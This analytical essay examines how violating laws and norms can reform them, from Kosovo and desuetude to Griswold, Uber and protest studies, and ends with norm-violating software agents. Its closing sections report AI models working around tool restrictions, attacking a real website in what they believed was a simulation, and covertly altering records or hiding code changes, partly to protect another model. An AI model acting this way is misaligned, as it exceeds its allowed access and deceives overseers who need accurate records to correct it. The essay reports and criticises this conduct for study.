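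As an attempt at reform, the bombing achieved little. Several NATO governments said it should not set a precedent, so they were not proposing a rule for others to use. In 2000 the Group of 77, which speaks for most developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. When the UN's members accepted a "responsibility to protect" populations from atrocities in 2005, they left the use of force to the Security Council. Russia nevertheless cited Kosovo when it annexed Crimea in 2014. By Buchanan's standards, a state can be justified in breaking a law for the sake of reform and still give less scrupulous states an argument they can use.

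### Laws that die of disuse

Custom can also undo law inside a country. Under the doctrine of desuetude, a statute lapses if people have long ignored it and officials have long let them. Roman lawyers reasoned that statutes bind people only because the people have accepted them, and that people can express their will just as well by what they do as by voting. Desuetude comes closer to Castelfranchi's causal claim than any other legal doctrine about violation.

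A modern example comes from West Virginia. The manager of an oil company had embezzled $395,515. The owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz, negotiated an agreement under which the manager would repay the money and the family would not have him prosecuted. A 1923 statute, with roots in the reign of Elizabeth I, made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting an offence, and the state bar's ethics committee wanted to reprimand Printz. Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz*, dismissed the charges and set three conditions for treating a criminal statute as dead:

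1. It forbids only conduct that is wrong because the law says so, and not conduct that is wrong in itself.
2. People have violated it openly and widely for a long time.
3. Officials have conspicuously declined to enforce it.

The first condition keeps laws against serious crimes in force. If nobody had prosecuted an axe murder for a century, everyone would still know not to commit one. The other two protect people like Printz, who had no fair warning that anyone might use the statute against him, since the last reported prosecution under it was in 1938. Neely struck down only the part that stopped victims from asking for their own money back. Demanding an extra $20,000 for keeping quiet would still be extortion, and the legislature could revive the whole statute by passing it again.

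The evidence for the second condition was thin, however. Neely relied mainly on a legal handbook that treated such bargains as normal and on the lack of successful prosecutions. But people make these bargains in private, so a court has trouble telling a law that everyone breaks from one that nobody has had occasion to enforce. Scottish courts require more than neglect. According to *Acts of Parliaments of Scotland* in Hansard, Parliament's record, an old Scottish Act can lapse only if there is proof of a practice contrary to it, so somebody must have done what the Act forbids.

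Most legal systems in the English tradition reject the doctrine that disuse can repeal a law. In an 1819 debate recorded in Hansard, one speaker called it the law of every country in Europe except England, and another conceded that even in Scotland it could not repeal Acts passed since the union with England in 1707. The usual objection is that making and repealing laws are both the legislature's job. If disuse could repeal a law, officials could abolish any statute they disliked by not enforcing it.

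In 1953, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether two laws were still valid after long disuse. A restaurant in Washington had refused to serve Black customers, which local laws of 1872 and 1873 made a crime. The authorities had ignored both laws for so long that some judges thought them unenforceable. The court held that they were still valid, because the executive does not repeal a law by failing to enforce it. Long disuse could at most be a reason for leniency toward someone who had not known the law existed.

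Restaurant owners had broken these laws for decades to keep their white customers happy, and officials had let them. Under a simple doctrine of disuse, the owners would have repealed the laws at the expense of the people the laws protected. Neely's first condition might have saved the laws, since racial discrimination is wrong in itself. But many American judges of the early twentieth century would have denied this, and the condition would not have helped in their courts. Disuse is better evidence that a law has lost its purpose when the people it was meant to protect have also stopped relying on it, as the victims of embezzlement had in West Virginia. Where courts reject the doctrine, legislators have to repeal disused laws, as many parliaments eventually did with their laws against blasphemy.

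### Breaking a law to get a ruling

Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879. By the middle of the twentieth century, drug stores in the state sold them openly and the police did nothing. But the ban still kept doctors from opening birth control clinics, which mattered most to women without a private physician.

Opponents challenged the ban in court but failed for lack of a real dispute. In 1940 the state prosecuted two doctors and a nurse in a test case, won a ruling that the law was valid, and then dropped the charges. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge in 1943 because the doctor who brought it had no standing to sue. In 1961 it dismissed another because the state hardly ever enforced the law, which Justice Felix Frankfurter described as "dead words".

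Estelle Griswold, who directed the state's Planned Parenthood League, then announced that she would open a clinic to defy the ban. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Griswold v. Connecticut (1965)* quotes her as saying, "It is our hope that someone will complain". She and the gynaecologist Lee Buxton opened the clinic in New Haven that November. Detectives came almost at once, the authorities closed it within days, and a court fined Griswold and Buxton $100 each. They appealed, and on 7 June 1965 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that married couples had a right to use contraceptives, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia reports.

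For decades, shopkeepers broke Connecticut's contraception law for profit and couples broke it for convenience. The court left the law alone because these violations made it look harmless. Griswold broke it once, in public, and asked the police to act. Her violation worked because it gave a court a case to decide. A shopkeeper who insisted on being arrested could have done the same.

A test case can also make a bad law stronger. In 1892 a group of citizens in New Orleans arranged for Homer Plessy to sit in a railway carriage reserved for white passengers, so that the courts would have to rule on Louisiana's segregation law. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1896, which gave segregation constitutional backing for more than half a century. Plessy's defiance was as open and principled as Griswold's, but his case ended differently because different judges decided it.

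Not every test case requires someone to break a law. The parents who sued over segregated schools in the 1950s had broken none. They could sue because the law was already harming their children. A violation is needed mainly where courts will not hear a challenge until the state has punished somebody. Breaking a law to create a test case also works only where courts can strike down statutes. British courts, for example, cannot strike down Acts of Parliament.

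### Squatters and sit-ins

*Property Outlaws* (Peñalver and Katyal, 2007) argues that people who break property law have done much to improve it. It distinguishes acquisitive outlaws, who want the property for themselves, from expressive outlaws, who want to send a message. Settlers in the nineteenth-century American West were acquisitive outlaws who occupied public land without permission. Congress responded by giving them the first chance to buy the land they lived on, and in 1862 the Homestead Act offered farms to settlers at almost no cost. The Black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in 1960 were expressive outlaws.

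In the book that grew out of the article, Peñalver and Katyal ask whether a government should switch on a hypothetical machine that detects every violation of property rights at no cost. *Property Outlaws*, a note by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that they think the government would lose two benefits by doing so. Violations, including some selfish ones, can move property to people who value it more when the market fails to do so, and can produce information that legislators and voters need.

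In *Order with Outlaws?*, Fennell is most convinced by the argument that breaking the law can reveal information. A person who risks a penalty shows how much she wants something. A sit-in let onlookers see an integrated lunch counter, which changed the minds of some people who had leaned towards segregation. Widespread squatting may show that a society has left many people with nowhere to live. But most violations of property law reveal no such information, so Fennell looks for a way to identify those that do.

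Fennell distinguishes violations by what the violator takes. A shoplifter who steals a scarf could have bought it, so the theft shows only that he would rather not pay. The students at the lunch counter were willing to pay the normal price. They overrode only the owner's power to refuse them, and there was no good substitute for what he refused. A violation like theirs is more likely to expose a fault in the law. Selecting expressive outlaws over acquisitive ones would not work, because a racist owner who illegally refuses to serve Black customers is also sending a message.

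Fennell would keep penalties for such violations fairly high, because breaking a law shows how much a person cares only if she risks something by doing it. She warns against preventing the violation before anyone sees it. Her reasoning fits the lunch counter sit-ins well, but a large company, like the rich driver who pays every parking ticket, can accept a fine without showing much about how strongly it cares.

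The law adapted to the settlers at the expense of people who had no political influence. Much of the land that Congress gave the settlers had belonged to Native Americans, whom the government had removed by force or by treaties it did not keep. Lawmakers rewarded the squatters partly because squatters could vote.

In *Property In-Laws*, Garnett (2007) doubts that outlaws unsettle rigid laws. She suspects that they usually respond to property rights that are already unsettled. On the frontier, surveys were late and titles were unclear, so squatting may have resulted from the disorder that Congress eventually fixed, rather than prompting Congress to fix it.

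### Companies that break the law

Some companies set out to change the law by breaking it. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2017) use the title phrase for business plans that depend on changing the law. Ride-hailing is the best-known case. Many cities required taxi drivers to hold a special licence and charge fixed fares, and some sold only a limited number of permits, called medallions. Uber and Lyft let people drive passengers in their own cars without a special licence, fixed fares or a medallion.

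Hughes describes what followed in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*. In Miami-Dade, the two companies paid about $4 million in fines and carried on. In Philadelphia, they kept operating in violation of a court order. Both places eventually legalised them. In the Netherlands, regulators refused to legalise UberPop, which used unlicensed drivers, and Uber closed it down. The companies tried to win so many customers while they were still illegal that politicians would hesitate to take the service away.

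These firms resemble both the fare-dodger and the trader who offers credit notes. They wanted the taxi rules abolished, so in the long run they did not depend on other people's obedience. But while the rules lasted, they gained from that obedience, because licensed taxis had to charge more. Hughes regards this as a kind of theft from law-abiding competitors, because a company that relies on the law to protect its own bank account and premises can't fairly ignore the laws that protect other firms. He makes exceptions for laws that no reasonable person could defend, such as segregation laws, and for places with no political process for changing the law. He thinks Philadelphia's taxi rules had serious faults but did not fall under either exception.

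The legal scholar Charles Yablon judges the companies more kindly. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, he thinks Uber and Airbnb were practicing a form of law reform. In his view, they aimed at a change that would benefit society, and they broke the law openly enough for regulators to challenge them. It is doubtful that Uber was that open. In 2017 The New York Times reported that the company had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and had shown them cars that did not exist.

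Pollman (2018), in *Corporate Disobedience*, covers a wider range of cases, from brewers who defied prohibition to a cereal maker that printed forbidden health claims about fibre on its boxes. She concludes that corporate lawbreaking has done great harm but has also been "an engine for transforming various areas of law". She would distinguish the cases partly by whether the company acted openly and whether it sought to change the law or only reacted to enforcement. Ripken (2024), in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, argues that companies can also break laws out of conscience and that such resistance can enrich democratic debate.

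Selfish violation can change law, but ride-hailing suggests that it is hard to tell whether the change is for the better. Economists, some of whom worked for Uber, estimated that its cheapest service was worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in 2015 than they paid for it. But New York taxi medallions that had sold for over a million dollars in 2014 lost most of their value within a few years, and many of their owners were drivers who had borrowed to buy them. Profit shows that a law stands in the way of something people will pay for, but not whether the company earns it by serving them better or by passing costs on to others. A legislature has to find that out separately.

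In *Whither Uber*, Edelman (2015) worries more about the companies that will follow Uber. If cities forgive firms that broke the rules and became popular, others will ignore more rules, including some on insurance and brakes, and the firms that do best will be those that habitually ignore them. A city could legalise the service and still make the company give up what it earned illegally, which would preserve the reform and remove much of the reward for breaking the law.

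### What protest does to opinion

Companies can win over the public by offering cheaper rides, but protesters often have to inconvenience the people they want to persuade. Whether this is justified is a separate question from whether it works. Researchers have mostly studied how such protests affect opinion and votes, which may or may not lead to new laws.

In 2020 the political scientist Omar Wasow published a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. Newspapers and members of Congress discussed civil rights more, particularly after the police or white mobs had attacked peaceful marchers. When protesters started the violence, attention moved towards crime and disorder.

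Riots may break out in places that were already changing politically, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate their effect on votes. Rain in the week after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968 made riots less likely by keeping people off the streets, and it should not have otherwise affected how people voted in November. Wasow compared wetter and drier counties and estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election for Richard Nixon. This estimate needs caution because the range is wide and because neighbouring counties share their weather, so one rainy week provides fewer independent comparisons than the number of counties suggests.

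Wasow sorted protests by whether they were violent, not by whether they were legal. Many peaceful protesters broke laws against trespassing or marching without a permit, while others broke none. His results are therefore evidence for peaceful methods over violent ones, but they don't isolate the effect of breaking the law.

In studies with 3,650 participants, Eric Shuman and colleagues (2021) compared violent protest, ordinary peaceful protest and protest that is peaceful but breaks the rules, such as blocking a road. Among members of the advantaged group who most resisted change, peaceful rule-breaking raised support for concessions the most. It seemed to work because it put pressure on people while still giving them the impression that the protesters meant well. It had no such advantage among people already open to change.

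Matthew Feinberg and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in six experiments published in 2020. Participants read about or watched protests for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. They supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or damaged property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to its cause. They thought these actions immoral and felt they had less in common with the people who took them.

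The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Feinberg measured how much people supported a movement and its cause, while Shuman looked mainly at whether reluctant people would concede something to the movement. A commuter stuck behind a blockade may dislike the protesters and still want the government to settle with them. This would be encouraging for a campaigner who needs concessions from a government, but not for one who needs to win a referendum.

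A group that makes itself unpopular may help its more moderate allies. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The whole country heard about the blockades, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and some other event that week could have contributed. But Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) had found a similar effect in experiments that randomly assigned people to read about radical or moderate tactics. Moderate groups gained support when the radicals used extreme methods, apparently because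 the contrast made the moderates look more reasonable.

Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) compared people whom a long-running German survey happened to interview just before climate protests with people it interviewed just after. Among 24,535 respondents, concern about climate change was on average 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest, and they found no group whose concern clearly fell. The protests included ordinary demonstrations and civil disobedience.

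Effects of this size are easy to miss and may not last. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons (2024) followed fourteen American protest movements between 2017 and 2022. The protests produced a lot of online activity, but only the wave that followed a police officer's murder of George Floyd in 2020 had a detectable effect on people's political views or votes. A 2025 review by Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues covered 50 studies of climate activism and found strong evidence that it can shift public opinion and news coverage, though the evidence was less certain for disruptive tactics and much weaker for effects on policy.

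### Whether the violation caused the change

When people break a law and officials later repeal it, something else may have caused both. Declining religious belief, for example, may explain both blasphemy and the repeal of the laws against it. New technology can also lead people to break a law and officials to change it. Offshore drilling was becoming practical in the 1940s, and Britain and Venezuela had already divided the sea floor between Trinidad and the mainland by treaty in 1942. Someone would probably have claimed a continental shelf soon even if Truman had not.

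Historians also write less about defiance that fails. Suppose people openly defy 200 laws and 20 of them change within ten years, a success rate of 10 per cent. If historians write about all 20 successes but only 20 of the 180 failures, a reader who counts the published cases will conclude that defiance works half the time. And if 16 of 200 similar laws that nobody defied also change, defiance raises the rate only from 8 to 10 per cent.

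Even that comparison could overstate or understate how well defiance works. It would overstate the effect if campaigners choose laws that are already losing support. It would understate the effect if they follow Rawls's advice and disobey only after ordinary appeals have failed, because the laws they defy would then be the hardest to change.

The best-known count of resistance campaigns, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, has a similar gap. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. But the count includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so it leaves out attempts that the police suppressed before they grew that large. Small nonviolent campaigns may be especially easy to overlook because they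 leave no battles to record.

Connecticut's contraception ban is the clearest case of lawbreaking helping to change a law. The Supreme Court had refused to rule on the ban until somebody faced punishment, and Griswold's arrest removed that obstacle. Without her arrest, the ban would have lasted at least a little longer. The arrest does not explain why seven judges then agreed with her, and Plessy's similar arrest had led to the opposite result. Ride-hailing firms used much the same method in Philadelphia and the Netherlands but succeeded only in Philadelphia, so their lawbreaking alone can't have been enough.

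Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews dealt with both problems unusually well in a 2015 study of the lunch-counter sit-ins. Their data covered 334 Southern cities, including those where nobody protested and those where protest failed. They controlled for conditions that might have produced both sit-ins and reform, such as a strong local movement or a friendlier political climate. A sit-in greatly raised the chance that a city's lunch counters would desegregate, and so did sit-ins in nearby cities. Desegregation was also more likely where opponents were weak and where Black customers had money to withhold. Those who gave way were mostly shop owners, who were losing trade every day and could change their policy overnight. Legislators whose voters favoured segregation had much less reason to hurry, and Congress did not outlaw segregated lunch counters until 1964.

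## Artificial agents that can break norms

Software designers can decide in advance whether their programs will be able to break norms, whereas courts and city councils deal with people who already can. Violability was therefore a practical matter for computer scientists, and Castelfranchi wrote his paper for one of their workshops.

In multi-agent systems, many programs pursue separate goals in a shared environment, such as an online market. In the preface to their workshop volume, Noriega and Sensoy describe open systems, which programs working for different people can join and leave at will. Whoever runs an open system can't look inside the programs or control their decisions, and some of the programs may be malicious or badly made.

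Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, compare governing such a system by regimentation, which builds in barriers, with governing it by sanctions. In one of their examples, a 10-kilometre road has a limit of 15 kilometres an hour, and the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. Obeying the limit defeats this aim because the trip then takes 40 minutes, whereas at 20 kilometres an hour it takes 30. A system that recorded this could raise the limit to 20, or cut the fine from €10,000 to €5 so that more cars broke the limit.

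If a barrier had limited every car to a speed of 15, the designer would have known that the cars were late, but not how traffic behaved at 20. In this example she could have calculated the answer by hand. The record would be more useful on a crowded road, where speed affects queues and accidents in ways that are hard to predict. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume perfect monitoring and report no experiment.

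Castelfranchi wanted artificial agents to be able to violate norms "in the right situation" and to act as watchmen who understand why people obey or break norms. He did not explain how a program would recognise the right situation, but later researchers have proposed several ways.

### Weighing the values behind a rule

In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) want agents to consider what a norm is for. Their main example is the British rule that drivers must keep left, which serves progress and safety. In the example, a parked car blocks one driver's lane while another car approaches, and both moving cars could stop in time. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations of actions.

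| What the agent's car does | What the approaching car does | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Anything | The agent's progress and safety |
| Stops | Anything | The agent's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | The progress and safety of both cars |
| Changes lane | Stops | The other car's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | The other car's progress and safety |
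| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Perhaps pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Anything | Perhaps pedestrians' safety |

An agent that ranks safety above progress will stop, because pulling out is safe only if an approaching driver gives way. An agent that ranks progress higher may pull out and rely on the other driver to be less reckless. If nobody is approaching, changing lane harms no one, so it is better than obeying the rule or using the pavement, even if pedestrians are unlikely. The agent can therefore use the same reasoning to decide whether to break the rule and how.

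An agent's choice depends on how it ranks the values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving acceptable rankings from court decisions and from stories with a moral. In their earlier paper, they also suggest that an agent should not rank its own lesser values above other people's more important ones. This would rule out many selfish violations. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, for instance, the ant would not be allowed to let the grasshopper starve just to have a more pleasant winter.

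But they notice that the ant's refusal could also count as justice, since the grasshopper knew that winter was coming and chose to sing. Calling it justice makes the refusal easier to defend without changing the facts. Castelfranchi warned that people similarly use injustice as an alibi, and a designer could build such an alibi into a program by choosing which values to attach to each action.

### A duty to deviate

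For Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, a responsible agent must sometimes break a norm, and not merely be able to. They list four kinds of reason: the interests of the person the agent serves, that person's values, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself. They then adapt three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Applied to a driverless car that has crossed to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, the tests are:

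- Objective: was a collision really about to happen?
- Subjective: did the car believe that it was?
- Practical: was it wise to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one?

Singh and Singh look to court cases for evidence of how people judge violations in practice. In 1910, Vermont's Supreme Court held that a man caught in a storm with his family was entitled to tie his boat to a stranger's dock. In 1976, California's Supreme Court allowed a murdered woman's parents to sue over a psychiatrist's failure to warn her. His patient had told him of the plan to kill her, and the court held that the danger outweighed the usual duty of confidentiality. Singh and Singh also conclude from the cases that an agent need not break a norm to prevent harm that it could not have foreseen.

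These cases support exceptions better than they support defiance, because in each the court found that the law itself allowed or required the departure. The judges also had months to hear evidence, whereas a car may have less than a second to decide. And the list of reasons allows some bad violations. In one of Singh and Singh's examples, a car drives at night without headlights so that nosy neighbours won't notice its passenger coming home. This protects the passenger's privacy but endangers anyone crossing the street, so ruling out bad violations depends mostly on the practical test.

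Agents that break norms selfishly are easier to build. Singh and Singh mention that Tesla announced an "assertive" mode in 2022 in which its cars could roll slowly through junctions where the law generally required a full stop. This saved the driver a few seconds while exposing other people to part of the risk.

### Agents that explain themselves

*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) used a simulation to test whether explaining violations helps new norms emerge. Each agent decided whether to let its owner's phone ring, which affected the owner, the caller and anyone nearby. The settings were homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. The agent of someone nearby could penalise a choice it judged wrong.

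Some agents followed fixed rules. Others developed their own rules by trial and error, keeping and recombining those that brought good results. A third group learned in the same way but also explained their choices by citing the rules behind them, such as "ring for urgent calls". A neighbour's agent then considered any cited rules that it also held, and imposed no penalty if it would have made the same choice.

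Agrawal and colleagues ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. In the table, the first figure is the average payoff, and the second is the share of actions that the affected agents saw as complying with norms. Payoffs are comparable only within a row, because they are counted differently in each society.

| Society | Fixed rules | Learning without explanations | Learning with explanations |
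|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: agents count only their own payoff | 0.68; 27% | 1.10; 49% | 1.55; 68% |
| Pragmatic: agents count everyone's equally | 0.68; 27% | 1.21; 56% | 1.94; 89% |
| Considerate: agents count only other people's | 0.69; 27% | 0.97; 70% | 1.93; 77% |
| Mixed | 0.67; 27% | 1.12; 58% | 1.76; 78% |

In the pragmatic society, agents that could not explain themselves settled on cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls or for family, while agents that could explain themselves let the phone ring every time. In the selfish society, agents settled on the same norms with or without explanations, ringing for urgent calls and ignoring casual calls from strangers. Explanations still made penalties rarer, because neighbours accepted selfish reasons that they would have acted on themselves. An accepted explanation may therefore show only that two agents are alike, not that the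 violation was justified.

Part of the benefit also came from how the payoffs were set. A neighbour in the library lost 1 when a phone rang, but gained 1 if its agent accepted the explanation. People might forgive a ringing phone once they know the reason, but few would prefer it to silence. The results held with a second set of payoffs, taken from earlier work. In both sets, however, the explanations were honest by design, because agents cited the rules that had produced their choices.

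### Four kinds of disobedience

Institutions also need to know what to do with an explanation. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) define disobedience as intentional violation and divide it into four types. They think a system that only detects violations will punish some that it should excuse and ignore others that it should learn from.

| Type | Example | Reason offered | Attitude to publicity | Attitude to the sanction | Response |
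|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | No justification | Hides the act | Hopes to avoid it | Sanction the agent and audit the monitoring |
| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | A justification | Indifferent | Expects a waiver | Record the violation, waive the sanction and keep the norm |
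| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks and breastfeeding | An explanation of why the rule should change | Seeks it | Accepts it | Sanction the agent and record the protest for a review of the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that he can afford the fines | None | Seeks it | Welcomes it | Sanction the agent and exclude the case from the review of the rule |

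Unintentional violations form a separate category. An agent that did not know about a norm can offer an excuse, and the institution should respond mildly and make the norm clearer.

The institution first determines whether a norm applied and whether the agent broke it. It then checks the agent's reason, which must be relevant, fit the agent's account of events and not conflict with reliable evidence. Finally, it assigns the violation to exactly one type and responds. Any intentional violation that does not meet the conditions for another type counts as direct.

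The marks the system uses to classify violations resemble the signs of principle that people look for in human lawbreakers, and they fail in similar ways. The system would class someone who secretly hid refugees as a direct violator. Slavkovik and colleagues leave out whistleblowing because they consider it specific to privacy, though they note that, unlike civil disobedience, it can be anonymous. Their definition requires a troll to offer no reason, so a troll could avoid the label by inventing a plausible complaint about the rule. A landlord who wanted rent control repealed for his own profit could count as civilly disobedient if he overcharged openly and accepted the fine. The system also gives each violation only one type, so it cannot represent mixed motives.

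Slavkovik and colleagues also model the agent's own choice, using the example of the banned images, where an activist can obey the ban, post the images secretly, or post them openly in protest. They give each reason one weight for how much it supports an option and another for how much it counts against the alternative.

| Reason | Supports its own option | Counts against the other option |
|---|---|---|
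| For open defiance: public health | 3 | 2 |
| For open defiance: pressure for reform | 3 | 2 |
| For open defiance: taking an honest public stand | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for open defiance** | **8** | **5** |
| For obedience: avoiding a ban | 2 | 2 |
| For obedience: preserving general compliance | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for obedience** | **4** | **3** |

Open defiance is acceptable if the support for it at least equals the weight against it, and here the support is 8 and the weight against is 3. It is required if the weight against obeying exceeds the support for obeying, and here the weight against is 5 and the support is 4. Open defiance is also better than secret posting, by 6 against 4 and then 4 against 3, mainly because a hidden post puts little pressure on the platform.

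The two weights usefully separate what an agent may do from what it must do. But Slavkovik and colleagues stipulated the numbers. If avoiding a ban supported obedience by 3 instead of 2, the second comparison would be 5 against 5, and it would be acceptable for the activist to obey.

They also did not test the system, arguing that a toy version would teach them no more than analysis. They assume that the institution never makes mistakes, though they acknowledge that agents should be able to contest its decisions. This assumption matters most in cases of protest. The platform that wrote the rule about images would also judge whether the activists' explanation was valid, and it might lose advertisers by agreeing with them.

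### The case against violability in software

All these proposals rely on the agent's reasons, which may be false. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping when they could not finish a task, for example by using link shorteners to get past a length limit in their web tools (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. It also warned that a model's own explanations do not reliably establish its motives (iXBT, a Russian site, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию*, 2026).

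If that warning is right, an institution that sorts violations by their stated reasons can go wrong even when no one is trying to deceive it. But the link shorteners are also evidence against relying on barriers. A limit that stops a simple program may only slow down a capable one, so designers who choose barriers still need to influence what the agent tries to do.

An agent's reason for breaking a norm can also be sincere but mistaken. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an earlier incident in which evaluators had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The belief that this was a simulation would pass Singh and Singh's subjective test but fail their objective one.

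Four runs with the same error illustrate how artificial agents can all fail in the same way, which human violators rarely do. People who judge exceptions for themselves can do more harm than good, but they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly seeing an emergency in thick fog. About 10 of them will speed. If 1,000 cars instead run one program, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing this flaw, either all of them will speed or none will. The average is 10 in both cases, but a town can cope with 10 speeding cars much better than with 1,000. However, when all the cars run the same program, one update can correct them all.

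Copies of one program could also change how quickly a group moves from one norm to another. In the invented market, 16 of the 20 traders had to switch to notes in the same week. That would take about 3 trillion weeks if they deviated independently. If one program traded for all 16 and had a 10 per cent chance of deviating in any week, they would switch about once in ten weeks. The program could abandon a good norm as easily as a bad one, and its designer would have more influence over the result than the traders.

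Sanctions are another weak point. Bench-Capon and Modgil note in their earlier paper that software feels neither pleasure nor pain and that people can easily replace it. A fine influences a program's choice only if the program's designers give it a weight, as Slavkovik and colleagues did with the ban. Otherwise the penalty has to reach the owner or the manufacturer, who may treat it as a business cost, as ride-hailing companies did. Accepting a penalty is also weaker evidence of sincerity in a program than in a person, because the program may have nothing to lose.

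Sanctions could still work by leading to correction. A developer who learns of a violation can retrain the program, whether or not the program dislikes being sanctioned. This is close to Castelfranchi's view that the main purpose of sanctions is to inform, but it works only if developers find out what their programs have done.

These objections are most serious where an agent can do irreversible harm quickly and on many machines, but they do not make barriers safe everywhere. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that designers can prove mathematically that a barrier prevents a bad outcome, but only in situations that the designers' model includes. For example, bollards around the park that bans vehicles would also keep out the ambulance.

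### Refusing openly and deviating in secret

An agent can also refuse to carry out an instruction. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross because the light is green. The dog backs away because a car is running the red light. If the dog is wrong, its owner loses a few seconds and can give the command again.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues defend a legal version of such refusal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes positions, such as government work, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. The agents should refuse orders to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent can violate its owner's instructions in order to obey a more important norm.

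An agent that follows the law as a whole might still break a particular rule, such as a speed limit when driving a dying passenger to hospital, and rely on the defence of necessity. A deeper objection to designing agents to follow the law is that the law may be unjust. An agent that refused only illegal orders would have helped to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act if ordered to.

Some developers allow refusal on moral grounds as well. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to act as a conscientious objector, even towards Anthropic. Claude may raise concerns, propose alternatives or decline, but it should not use deception, sabotage or deliberately poor work to get its way. It should make clear that it is declining, though it need not always give its reasons. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models likewise should not pass off deliberately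 weak work as their best, and should instead refuse or admit the limits of the result.

Covert deviation is different. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Some had a motive of their own, such as protecting another model. Even a well-meaning agent would do harm this way if it had misjudged the facts, because it would act on its mistake and destroy the evidence others needed to correct it.

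Open refusal can help change norms, too. If many copies of a model refuse the same instruction and say so, the people in charge can ask whether the instruction or the model is wrong. They learn nothing from copies that quietly ignore it, much as Connecticut's courts learned little from shopkeepers who sold contraceptives without asking for a ruling.

Refusal can cause harm, since a patient may die if a medical system declines to act. It may also achieve little under a government that persecutes people. A human clerk might do more good by quietly losing files than by refusing to process them, and officials could replace a program that refused. But a developer who trained programs to lose files for good causes would be training them to deceive honest employers whenever the programs misjudged a cause, and those employers would have no reliable way to notice.
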